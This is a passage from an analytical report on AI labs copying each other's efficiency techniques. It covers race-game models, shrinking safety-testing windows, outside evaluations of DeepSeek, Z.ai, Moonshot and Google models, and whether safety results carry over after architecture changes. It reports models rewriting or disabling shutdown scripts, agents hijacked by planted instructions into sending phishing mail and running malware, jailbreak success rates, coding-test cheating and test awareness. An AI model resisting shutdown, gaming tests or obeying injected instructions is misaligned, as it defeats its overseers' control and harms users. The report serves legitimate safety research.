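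Copying can also bring in new competitors by making a capable model cheaper to build. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity at 1 and full information, the modelled chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Halving the spread of capabilities between two teams also raises the chance to 83%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

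### Testing the assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single prize, but AI companies release models every few months and the runners-up still find customers, so losing one launch by a few weeks is far from a disaster. For most releases that implies low enmity, and the table gives little reason to fear copying. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the stakes may grow. Companies use their strongest models internally first, and models that automate AI research could help the leading company pull further ahead. If so, companies have reason to compete hard for even a small lead, and tests run just before public release come too late. This argument is about incentives, and they acknowledge how little outsiders know about internal use.

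The assumption that the highest score always wins is also too strong. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace it with a formula that leaves room for luck. Their subject is states competing for a military technology. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, then

chance that state 1 wins = exp(*m k*₁) / (exp(*m k*₁) + exp(*m k*₂)),

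where *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. With equal safety and *m* = 1, cutting a lead from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the leader's chance of winning from 60% to 52%. With *m* = 10 it falls from 98% to 73%, so the leader has much more reason to respond. More decisive races are usually more dangerous in their analysis. They expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. A recipe that has already worked at another lab may fit that description.

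Armstrong and colleagues also let the follower see exactly how far behind it is, and find that this information makes races more dangerous. In their two-team example, the chance of disaster is 50% when nobody knows any team's capability and 67% when everybody knows every team's. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. In their model, public knowledge is less risky overall than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. Copying narrows the gap between labs, which makes knowledge of that gap more dangerous.

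Information about what rivals are doing has a different effect from information about what they can do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep developing a technology until they choose to stop, with a risk of disaster that grows or stays level as they continue. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the proportional gain in profit from continuing equals the risk of disaster. If they find out too slowly, both may race forever. By analogy, a lab that could see its rival still testing would have less reason to cut its own tests short.

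In the 2013 race model, gaining a unit of safety means losing a unit of capability. This roughly fits a testing window that delays a launch, but not automated tests that run during training or better questions written by extra staff, which are what an efficiency saving can fund. The model also assumes that only the winner's safety matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that a race is more dangerous the more the loser's conduct affects safety compared with the winner's. Their version is closer to an industry in which adopters release capable models of their own.

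Teams in the 2013 race choose their level of safety once and never respond to each other afterwards. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. In one equilibrium, called pacing, the leader runs a chosen distance ahead and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. A follower that copies the leader's methods could therefore end the pause early. The two firms, now level, would then both pause unless they were already far ahead of safety research.

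With a constant risk above the safety line, two level firms do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing if

yearly risk of disaster ≥ (top speed − speed of safety research) × profit growth per unit of joint progress.

Fudenberg and Koh set the top speed at 1. If safety research moves at 0.5 and a unit of joint progress raises each firm's profits by 10%, pacing is worthwhile when the risk is at least 5% a year. They don't study a change in top speed, but the same calculation applies. If a shared efficiency technique doubled the top speed while safety research stayed at 0.5, pacing would be worthwhile only at a risk of 15% or more. So a shared technique can make racing more attractive even when neither firm gains a lead. Racing can also persist as a second equilibrium when pacing would be better for both firms.

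All of these theories assume that players work out their best strategy, but there is little experimental evidence on whether people do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs. In each round, Safe development moved a player one step. Unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and had a better immediate payoff, but it carried a growing chance of a setback for that player at the end. The preregistered predictions failed. Neither raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% nor participants' general attitude to risk made a measurable difference to how often they chose Unsafe.

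Exploratory analysis suggested that players responded to each other. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. When both had just played Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds by about a quarter, though this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the effect of being ahead disappeared or reversed. Taken at face value, the pattern implies that copying would make the leader less careful by shrinking its lead, but would also give the follower less reason to take risks. However, the participants weren't running companies, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

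### When shared knowledge lowers the risk

In some theories of technology races, a narrower gap between rivals, or deliberate sharing, can make the race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about rival states, assumes that each state has a level of knowledge and can deploy a technology at or below that level. Deploying at the limit of its knowledge is a state's most dangerous choice. In one of the paper's numerical cases, a state with level-1 knowledge that deploys a level-1 system has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If it catches up to level 2 and still deploys a level-1 system, the chance is 1%.

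Catching up therefore lowers the overall risk if enmity is high and the follower's weaker technology has a decent chance of winning, because the follower would have gambled anyway. If either the enmity or the chance of winning is low, the follower would have held back, and catching up raises the risk by bringing it into the race. Among AI labs, the closest match to a follower that would have gambled anyway would be a capable but trailing company that is desperate to catch up and about to release a poorly tested model.

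The result also depends on knowledge bringing understanding as well as power, but an efficiency technique can bring power alone. A lab that copies an optimiser gets a stronger model without learning how the originating lab found and fixed its problems. The lab that copied it would then be like a state that reaches level 2 in capability with only level-1 knowledge of the risks.

Even shared safety knowledge can backfire in this analysis. With low enmity, the two states hold back if deploying their most powerful system carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. Below about 17%, both deploy it every time. Lowering the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the total danger. Further improvements reduce the danger, because both states are already deploying their most powerful systems.

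Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary draft, consider a bargain in which the leader shares some of its older discoveries and the follower stops pursuing the most powerful technology. If either side cheats, the race resumes. While the bargain holds, only the leader does risky research, so there are fewer accidents. The draft doesn't include spending on safety, but it notes that the follower's withdrawal would also relieve the pressure to cut corners.

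The bargain may work only if the gap is moderate. In one numerical example, both sides accept it when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the follower would rather try to win, and with a gap of three, the leader no longer fears the follower enough to share. When ordinary advances are worth less, a large gap is enough, since a follower that far behind will accept a deal or give up.

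Copying a published efficiency technique satisfies very few of these conditions. The adopting lab promises nothing in return and usually uses the technique to compete harder. Stafford and Trager also assume that shared discoveries carry no risk of failure, because the leader has already tested them. But a lab that adopts a training technique uses it to train a new model, with different data and possibly different faults, so the originating lab's tests don't show whether that model is safe. Unrestricted copying may even make such a bargain harder to reach, since a follower has less reason to accept limits in exchange for discoveries it can read in a paper.

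### Lead time at the originating lab

Copying saves the adopting lab time but can only reduce the time the originating lab has for testing. Suppose an originating lab is 60 days ahead of the lab in the worked example. It can extend its testing from 30 days to 90 and still launch no later than its rival. If the rival copies the technique and launches 35 days earlier, the originating lab can extend its testing to only 55 days. The rival still tests for 30 days, so only the originating lab loses testing time.

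This happens only if the adopting lab uses the time saved to launch earlier or to build a stronger model. If it uses all 35 days for testing, neither its launch date nor the other lab's lead changes. A mandatory waiting period could have a similar effect.

Gan estimates how much a lead can reduce risk, though the theory is about countries and its numbers are illustrative. In the theory, safety research adds to knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous. A year of research using the usual 5% share of chips cuts the risk at each later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. The leader can pause for about a year before the follower catches up. If faster copying shortened that to six months, the same formula would cut the risk only to 60%. Existing systems remain dangerous during the pause, so pausing still carries some risk. Gan also assumes that the follower builds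 up safety knowledge half as fast, so a change of leader would itself be harmful.

Lead time helps safety only if the leader uses it for safety work. The 2013 race model allows no other use, but a real company can also use the time to win customers or train a stronger model. *Racing to Ruin* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Amodei saying in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Neither offered to use up his company's lead by pausing alone. DeepSeek published its recipe for sparse attention, so it presumably wasn't counting on that technique for a long lead.

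A lab that wants to protect its lead can keep its methods secret. Secrecy about capabilities, however, can make pacing harder to sustain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, this happens when firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A lab could avoid some of this problem by disclosing what its model can do while keeping its training methods secret.

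## Testing times and published safety results, 2023 to 2026

AI developers rarely publish how long they test a model, so most of what outsiders know about testing times comes from people who have talked to reporters. More evidence exists on test results, because government institutes and private firms have examined several models whose developers adopted a rival's method.

### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

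In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, but was giving testers only days with o3, its newest reasoning model. People involved complained that tests were less thorough and had too few resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, and that one called the pace "reckless". Both articles summarise the same Financial Times story, so they count as one source.

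The two figures may not measure the same thing. A tester who receives a model late can have only a few days with it even if the company's own tests ran for weeks, and neither outlet gives a total for o3. If the total did fall from six months to a week, testers would have had to work about 26 times as fast to complete the same programme. In the earlier illustration, a one-week window would allow all four days of automated tests but leave only three days for the four weeks of human work.

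OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could well account for much of the time saved on question sets and simulated tasks, but it is a weaker answer to the Financial Times's most specific complaint, which concerned a demanding form of elicitation that OpenAI had committed to. Testers give a model extra training on, for example, biology data to see how much it could help someone make a weapon, which requires custom datasets and outside experts. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had run such tests only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, included such a result only for GPT-4o, an earlier model. OpenAI answered that no standard requires these tests and that it documents what it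 does.

Some testers also worked on checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still in training. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic ran its final rounds of tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released, so a competing company was able to do this. However, Anthropic's programme included no tests for chemical risks.

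The newspaper's sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed general haste, telling reporters that the companies were "all in a rush". DeepSeek had released R1, its answer to OpenAI's reasoning models, three months earlier, but neither summary mentions DeepSeek as a cause. OpenAI had also introduced reasoning models itself, so the account is evidence about competition. It would be evidence about copying only if rivals' imitations had reduced OpenAI's lead and OpenAI had shortened its tests as a result.

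### Release frequency and the Gemini 4 family

Ten leading Chinese AI companies launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that NDTV reported. NDTV itself counted at least 10 to 12 launches and updates by major American labs, of which it named five. These counts average one release every 19 days per Chinese company and one every 12 to 15 days per American lab. The American figure includes variants and reasoning settings of existing models, which can share many tests, so it overstates the number of new models to evaluate.

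Even so, a lab that gave every release a 30-day window would have several windows open at once. An outside institute that wanted to test every model would have had to start testing a new one almost every day. One month's count can't show whether the pace has increased, or how many releases were made possible by a copied technique.

Google released its Gemini 4 models in quick succession, with Hydrogen and Neon joining Argon and Carbon by early December 2026. Neon is relevant here because it is an efficiency product. At its default setting it costs 32% less per task than Carbon, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, and it matches much larger models on several tests of finding and exploiting software flaws. Google cited those test results as its reason for giving Neon safeguards comparable to Carbon's.

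The announcement includes these safety results:

- Neon took a misaligned action in 0.09% of cases on Google's agentic safety tests and passed 99.2% of its honesty tests.
- It took shortcuts on 2.45% of tasks in a test of cheating at coding, the lowest rate in the Gemini 4 family.
- It cheated on none of the tasks in a separate programming benchmark, as Carbon had.
- It resisted every planted instruction in an outside benchmark when it ran at its highest thinking level with real-time safeguards on.

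Automated tests can produce all of these numbers, so Google could update them for each model without slowing its releases. The last result applies only to the most careful setting, and many customers will choose a cheaper one. Other Gemini models also scored zero on that benchmark. When successive models all score zero, the benchmark can still detect a large deterioration, but it can't rank the models or detect a small improvement.

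Google also presents much of Neon's safety by comparing it with Carbon. For example, a monitor of the model's reasoning and actions raised fewer alerts during internal coding work than it had for Carbon. Such comparisons are quick and informative, but they depend on how well Google had tested Carbon. Neon is a successor in Google's own model family, so its results are relevant to frequent releases but don't show what happens when a lab adopts a method from outside.

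### DeepSeek-R1 after OpenAI's o1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI announced o1. OpenAI had shown that a reasoning model was possible, but DeepSeek worked out its own training method, so it copied an idea more than a documented technique. DeepSeek had no access to whatever OpenAI had learned about o1's faults during training.

Outside testers reported serious weaknesses in R1 within a couple of weeks of its release. Enkrypt AI, an American company that sells AI security, compared R1 with o1. Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* reported that, by Enkrypt's count, R1 was 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful output, four times as likely to write insecure code and three and a half times as likely to produce content on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Enkrypt got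 past R1's protections with 45% of its harmful prompts. If the elevenfold ratio comes from the same test, o1 failed on about 4%. The findings were preliminary, and Enkrypt benefits when customers worry about security.

Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania found that R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts they tried, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek*. The firm LatticeFlow AI tested small models trained on R1's outputs and ranked them lowest for cybersecurity. Its co-founder, Petar Tsankov, said DeepSeek's developers had concentrated on capabilities and toxicity and neglected other requirements.

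A government evaluation followed in September 2025, 253 days after R1's release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American ones. R1-0528, an update from May, was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. With a common jailbreak, it still answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

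The US government was not neutral. In the announcement, the Commerce Secretary declared that American AI "dominates". That is a reason to doubt the choice of comparisons, but a gap between 94% and 8% is too wide for framing to explain. The cause of the gap is much harder to establish, because OpenAI and DeepSeek differed in country, budget and experience as well as in who had the idea first.

### Z.ai's GLM-5.2

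Z.ai is a better test case because it documented its use of DeepSeek Sparse Attention in GLM-5. It released GLM-5.2, a later model in the same series, with open weights on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai published results for coding benchmarks but none for cyberattack capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. The assessment is dated 8 July, 22 days after the release, although it includes a company valuation from 17 July.

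CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Z.ai released the model without publishing any results on cyber capabilities, which concerned CAISI most.

GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a well-known jailbreak. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that required developing working exploits for software flaws over as many as 300 turns, but stated no malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 never refused. A developer that ran only the first test would have reported good safeguards. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

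GLM-5.2 did better on hijacking. None of the publicly available attacks took over an agent built on it. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, the model withstood more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers, so it did not test any filters that Z.ai may add to its paid service. It tested the American models' safeguards as the public gets them, including the classifiers that screen dangerous requests. This is a fair comparison of what a malicious user could obtain, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters. But it is poor evidence about training methods, because part of the difference comes from software outside the model.

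### Moonshot AI's Kimi models

CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025, 36 days after Moonshot AI released it. CAISI measured the model's capabilities and political censorship, and found the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The evaluation didn't cover refusals of harmful requests or resistance to hijacking, so it can't show whether Moonshot's safeguards were effective.

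Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A copy of its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 24 layers that use a gated version of the compressed attention DeepSeek introduced in 2024, and 69 layers that use another method. K3 came out at least 18 months after DeepSeek introduced its method, which gave Moonshot ample time to study it.

British and American government testers published a joint assessment seven days after the release and four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to publish the weights. That timing matters because nobody can recall weights once others have downloaded them. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's hosting arrangements limited them to a selective set of cyber tests. (UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

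One test was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, which makes it easier to attack than most real ones. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the browser engine behind Chrome, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had put GLM-5.2 at about 21% on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, so differences of a few points between reports mean little. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from trying in either test.

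The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 lags behind the best models. If Moonshot did train on a rival's outputs, these results reflect both distillation and the borrowed attention method, and outsiders can't separate the two effects.

### DeepSeek as the originating lab

Z.ai and Moonshot built on DeepSeek's attention methods, so DeepSeek's own releases provide the comparison. The system card for DeepSeek V3.2, its first full release with sparse attention, did not mention any safety tests before release, as Shakeel Hashim pointed out in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* in December 2025. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results. Hashim thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but objected that a developer has to test models to find out when one becomes dangerous.

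DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI published an evaluation about a week later. The evaluation covered capabilities and cost but not safeguards. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model matched American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026), which used some non-public tests, placed it about eight months behind American models. An evaluator who believed DeepSeek's figures would have prepared for a more capable model than the real one, which is the safer mistake.

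Other groups ran safety tests of V4 Pro. FAR.AI, an American research organisation, found the model's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas, according to Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026). DeepSeek then paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to test the August 2026 update. Concordia AI published its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) in late November. The two companies had fixed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not change or block the findings. Concordia AI could only send the model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary customer would.

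Concordia found the August version much safer than the April one. But when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Additional guardrails, a protective layer around the model that anyone who downloads the weights can leave off, recovered 18 to 47 of those points. In tests where the model could prevent its own shutdown, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

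Another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, found similar behaviour in V4.1 Flash, a smaller model that DeepSeek updated on 17 October. The model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it disabled the software in 2% of tests. Both groups noticed that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate of behaviour in ordinary use.

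Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek and finished testing eight days after the October release. In the first week after the release, V4.1 Flash processed about 33.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Although the test was quick, most of that week's users had adopted the model before any outside results existed.

The table lists the adopters alongside DeepSeek's own flagship. Each model's date is that of the main outside report on it, though small firms sometimes published sooner.

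| Model | Method taken from another lab, and lag | Days from release to report | What the report covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning through reinforcement learning, about 4 months after o1 | 253 | Capabilities, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, censorship |
| GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek Sparse Attention, at least 10 weeks (for GLM-5) | 22 | Capabilities, hijacking, cyber and biology safeguards |
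| Kimi K3 | DeepSeek's compressed attention, at least 18 months | 7 | Cyber capabilities and whether safeguards blocked them |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April version | For comparison: DeepSeek developed its own attention methods | 7 | Capabilities and cost |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | For comparison, as above | About 105 | Five areas of severe risk, jailbreaks, guardrails |

The two reports that came out within a week covered the least. Wider tests took at least three weeks, and the widest took months. This pattern fits the division between automated and human work, though evaluators also choose their scope for other reasons, such as the hosting problem with Kimi K3. An outside team can measure a model's capabilities in a week, but it will struggle to find out in that time how the model behaves under attack in several areas of risk.

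Llama 4's mixture-of-experts design doesn't by itself show that Meta copied DeepSeek, since Google and Mistral had both used the design before DeepSeek-V3. Some accounts describe Llama 4 as a response to DeepSeek because it used the design a few months after DeepSeek-V3 did.

### Delays at competing labs

Developers have sometimes slowed down despite competition. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. More capable models may therefore need longer schedules because testing them safely takes more preparation.

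A month later, according to a Reuters summary, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits it was given. By early December, at most about two months after the planned release, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes as the latest frontier model. OpenAI had also begun to admit some embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company and can start testing before a model is nearly final.

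These delays show that a lab under heavy competitive pressure can still change its plans because of test results. It is less clear how much OpenAI gave up. Two weeks is about an eighth of the four-month lead that the best closed models had over open-weight ones, but rivals such as Anthropic and Google were closer. OpenAI paused in response to risks in its own research, and nothing connects the pause to a copied technique. Evidence on copying would be a case where a lab held back a model built with a rival's method because the model's tests had gone badly.

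The nearest examples come from Chinese developers. Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun, test its Hy4 model before release in November 2026, according to Stan. In September, Z.ai worked with Concordia to examine the risks of its GLM models, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported a staged release of GLM-5.3 the same month. It isn't clear that Hy4 uses a rival's technique, but Z.ai is documented to have used one, and it sought outside help before Concordia's report on DeepSeek appeared.

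### Copying compared with other explanations

If copying weakens testing, labs that adopt a method should do worse than the labs that originated it, in otherwise similar circumstances. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1 seem to fit, since R1 was far easier to misuse. But the two labs were in very different circumstances, and DeepSeek also published no safety tests for V3.2, which introduced its own sparse attention method. This suggests that habit explains at least part of R1's record. OpenAI, which originated the method R1 followed, meanwhile faced complaints that it was shortening its own test periods.

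Z.ai and DeepSeek are a closer match because both are Chinese, publish their weights, and use the same attention technique. In the summer of 2026, Z.ai, the adopter, looked somewhat better. CAISI found its GLM-5.2 harder to hijack than the other open-weight models it evaluated, and less willing to answer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models. By November it was less clear which company was ahead. Concordia compared DeepSeek's August model with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 and found that, with guardrails on, DeepSeek's model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, though still clearly worse at avoiding persuasion on harmful topics. These results don't suggest that adopters as a group test less or build weaker safeguards, but a comparison of three companies could easily miss a moderate effect.

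Concordia also found that the dangerous capabilities of DeepSeek's V4 Pro were below the open-weight state of the art in all five areas. The other open-weight models in the comparison were GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so companies that adopted DeepSeek's methods had built models with more dangerous capabilities than DeepSeek's own. Even a thorough evaluation of V4 Pro by DeepSeek would have understated what those models could do.

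A lack of money is a poor explanation for missing safety reports, at least at Z.ai. The company had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a stock market value of about $65 billion in July 2026. The eight extra testers in the earlier example would cost $2.8 million a year at American salaries, less than 3% of its 2025 revenue.

Developers can also change their safety testing without changing how they acquire techniques. DeepSeek published a system card with no safety tests in December 2025, then commissioned an outside evaluation within a year. In that time, journalists, FAR.AI and the US government criticised the company, and other Chinese companies had begun to hire outside testers. Any of these could have prompted the evaluation. A change in how much DeepSeek borrowed from rivals is a much less likely cause.

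The choice of which models to test also biases the public record. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, so the record contains many outside tests of Chinese adopters. American labs may have adopted Chinese attention methods. Some people suspected this when cached text became cheaper, but the labs don't disclose it, so evaluators can't list them as adopters. The record therefore leaves out either the best evidence that copying is harmless, if those labs test as well as before, or evidence of damage, if they have cut corners.

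Published results are also hard to compare. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers 15 leading developers, observes that their self-assessments lack common standards and independent checks. Z.ai is silent on safeguards, so it might have run no tests, a few informal ones, or many that it didn't publish. The adoption lag doesn't show which, because Z.ai has not said how much of that time its testers had with GLM-5, or how long they had with the previous model.

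## Whether earlier safety results still hold after a change of architecture, optimiser or number format

Z.ai's two test versions of its model, one with DeepSeek's sparse attention and one with the older kind, tied on training loss and benchmarks. If they had also refused the same requests and shown the same dangerous capabilities, Z.ai could have relied on tests of the older version for much of its safety evaluation. In the earlier illustration, carrying over the findings from human testing cuts a lab's testing time from thirty-two days to four.

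To find out which case applies, researchers have to run the same safety tests on two models that differ only in the technique. They have done this dozens of times for low-precision copies of finished models but hardly ever for the other techniques, where most of the evidence is indirect. All the evidence concerns the techniques themselves rather than copying or competition. An optimiser should have the same effect in a lab that copied it as in the one that invented it, though the inventor has had longer to notice side effects.

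### New scores without new kinds of risk

There is a reasonable case for not worrying much about whether earlier safety results still hold. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck argues that none of the publicly known architecture changes since GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, is important for understanding alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend). He thinks most of what researchers know about misalignment doesn't depend on architecture or training details. He allows a few exceptions, such as the discovery of how to balance model size against training data, and reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason in text before they answer. His exceptions include none of the techniques discussed here.

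The argument covers only models broadly similar to today's Transformers. Buck offers the point about architecture as a judgement, without an experiment, while estimating how much company employees know that outsiders don't. He also thinks the details of how companies combine safety training with capability training may matter a good deal. Companies rarely publish those details, so a lab that copies a rival's architecture still has to supply its own safety training.

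Even if Buck is right, a lab can't simply reuse its old system card. He is talking about kinds of risk, whereas the system card reports scores. Suppose a model refuses 70% of a set of harmful requests before a change and 50% after it. Nobody has discovered a new danger, but a release decision that relied on the 70% would be wrong.

### Mixture of experts

Each layer of an ordinary, or dense, language model has an attention step, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes it. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward step in some or all layers with experts, and the router typically switches on two to eight of them for each token. Many recent models also have a shared expert that works on every token. DeepSeek's researchers introduced that design, and *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen, GLM, Kimi K2, Llama 4 and one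 of Google's Gemma 4 models among those that now use it.

Switching to a mixture-of-experts architecture could change when a model refuses, because the experts replace the feed-forward layers, which seem to matter most for refusals. In *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers moved weights from safety-trained models into versions without safety training. Across two pairs of models and four benchmarks, the ability to refuse transferred mainly with the feed-forward weights and much less with the attention weights. Whether a mixture-of-experts model refuses may therefore depend on which experts the router picks.

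Researchers disagree about how unevenly the experts share this work. *MESA*, a presentation by researchers from several Chinese universities and companies, reports that safety behaviour is concentrated in a few experts. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Output Dilution*, found moral content spread almost evenly in OLMoE, a small open model with 64 experts per layer. At the best layer, a simple classifier could tell moral from neutral sentences with at least 84% accuracy using the output of any single expert. Both findings could be right, because *Output Dilution* tested the base model, which had not been trained to refuse anything, and an expert can carry information about morality without influencing whether the model refuses.

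The same study comes closest to a controlled comparison of the two architectures. It compared OLMoE, which uses 1.3 billion parameters per token, with OLMo-2 1B, a dense model of similar active size from the same institute. Classifiers reading the models' internal states reached a peak accuracy of 99.0% on both. When Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to those states, accuracy collapsed at an average noise level of 0.92 in OLMoE and 3.81 in the dense model, a 4.2-fold difference (a figure caption in the paper gives 5.1). Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that averaging the experts' outputs leaves a signal 74 times smaller than the one from a dense layer, so the same noise obscures it more easily.

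That is a large difference, but it's hard to know what it means for safety. The noise had the same absolute size in both models, whereas real disturbances such as rounding errors tend to be smaller for smaller numbers. The dates in the two models' names are seven months apart, so the models probably differ in more than architecture. And the study measured moral information in base models, not refusals.

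Mixture of experts also complicates later training. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) reports that the routing of harmful requests drifted even when researchers fine-tuned models on harmless data, and that harmful answers became more common as the routing drifted. It also reports that the size of the drift correlated closely with the loss of safety. If a lab tests an intermediate version and then continues training, its results may therefore no longer hold for the final model.

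Which parts are trained also matters. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found the best balance when safety training targeted about 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer. Training fewer left the models less safe, while training more made them less capable and more likely to refuse harmless requests. *Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared training schedules on two designs, OLMoE and DeepSeek's, and got the best combination of reasoning and safety by training everything first and then holding the router fixed. A lab that moves from a dense model to a mixture of experts therefore can't assume its old safety training will work equally well.

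Mixture-of-experts models do not necessarily refuse less than dense ones. In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model refused 99% of openly harmful requests, compared with 60% to 80% for three dense models. (Diffusion language models fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right.) These models had different training histories, so the architecture may not have contributed to the gap. Meng and colleagues gave the shared experts extra safety training, which reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 60% and average capability by at most 1.4%.

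Nobody seems to have compared refusals between a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model trained on the same data and given the same safety training. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) did compare capability, and found that a carefully designed mixture of experts can outperform a dense model with the same total parameters and training computation. A lab that switches from dense to mixture-of-experts and keeps its computation constant should therefore expect its old dangerous-capability scores to be too low for the new model, whatever happens to refusals.

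### Compressed and sparse attention

Compressed attention stores less about each earlier token in the cache, and sparse attention uses only some of those tokens. If sparse attention skips a passage, that part of the model runs without it. The skipped passage could be a developer's instruction at the start of a long session, or an early remark that reveals why a user wants the answers.

A change of attention could affect refusals even though they seem to depend mostly on the feed-forward layers, because those layers can only work on what attention passes to them. The danger grows with the length of the text. An indexer that selects 512 entries omits nothing from a request of 100 tokens, so a lab could run thousands of short harmful questions without ever testing the selection.

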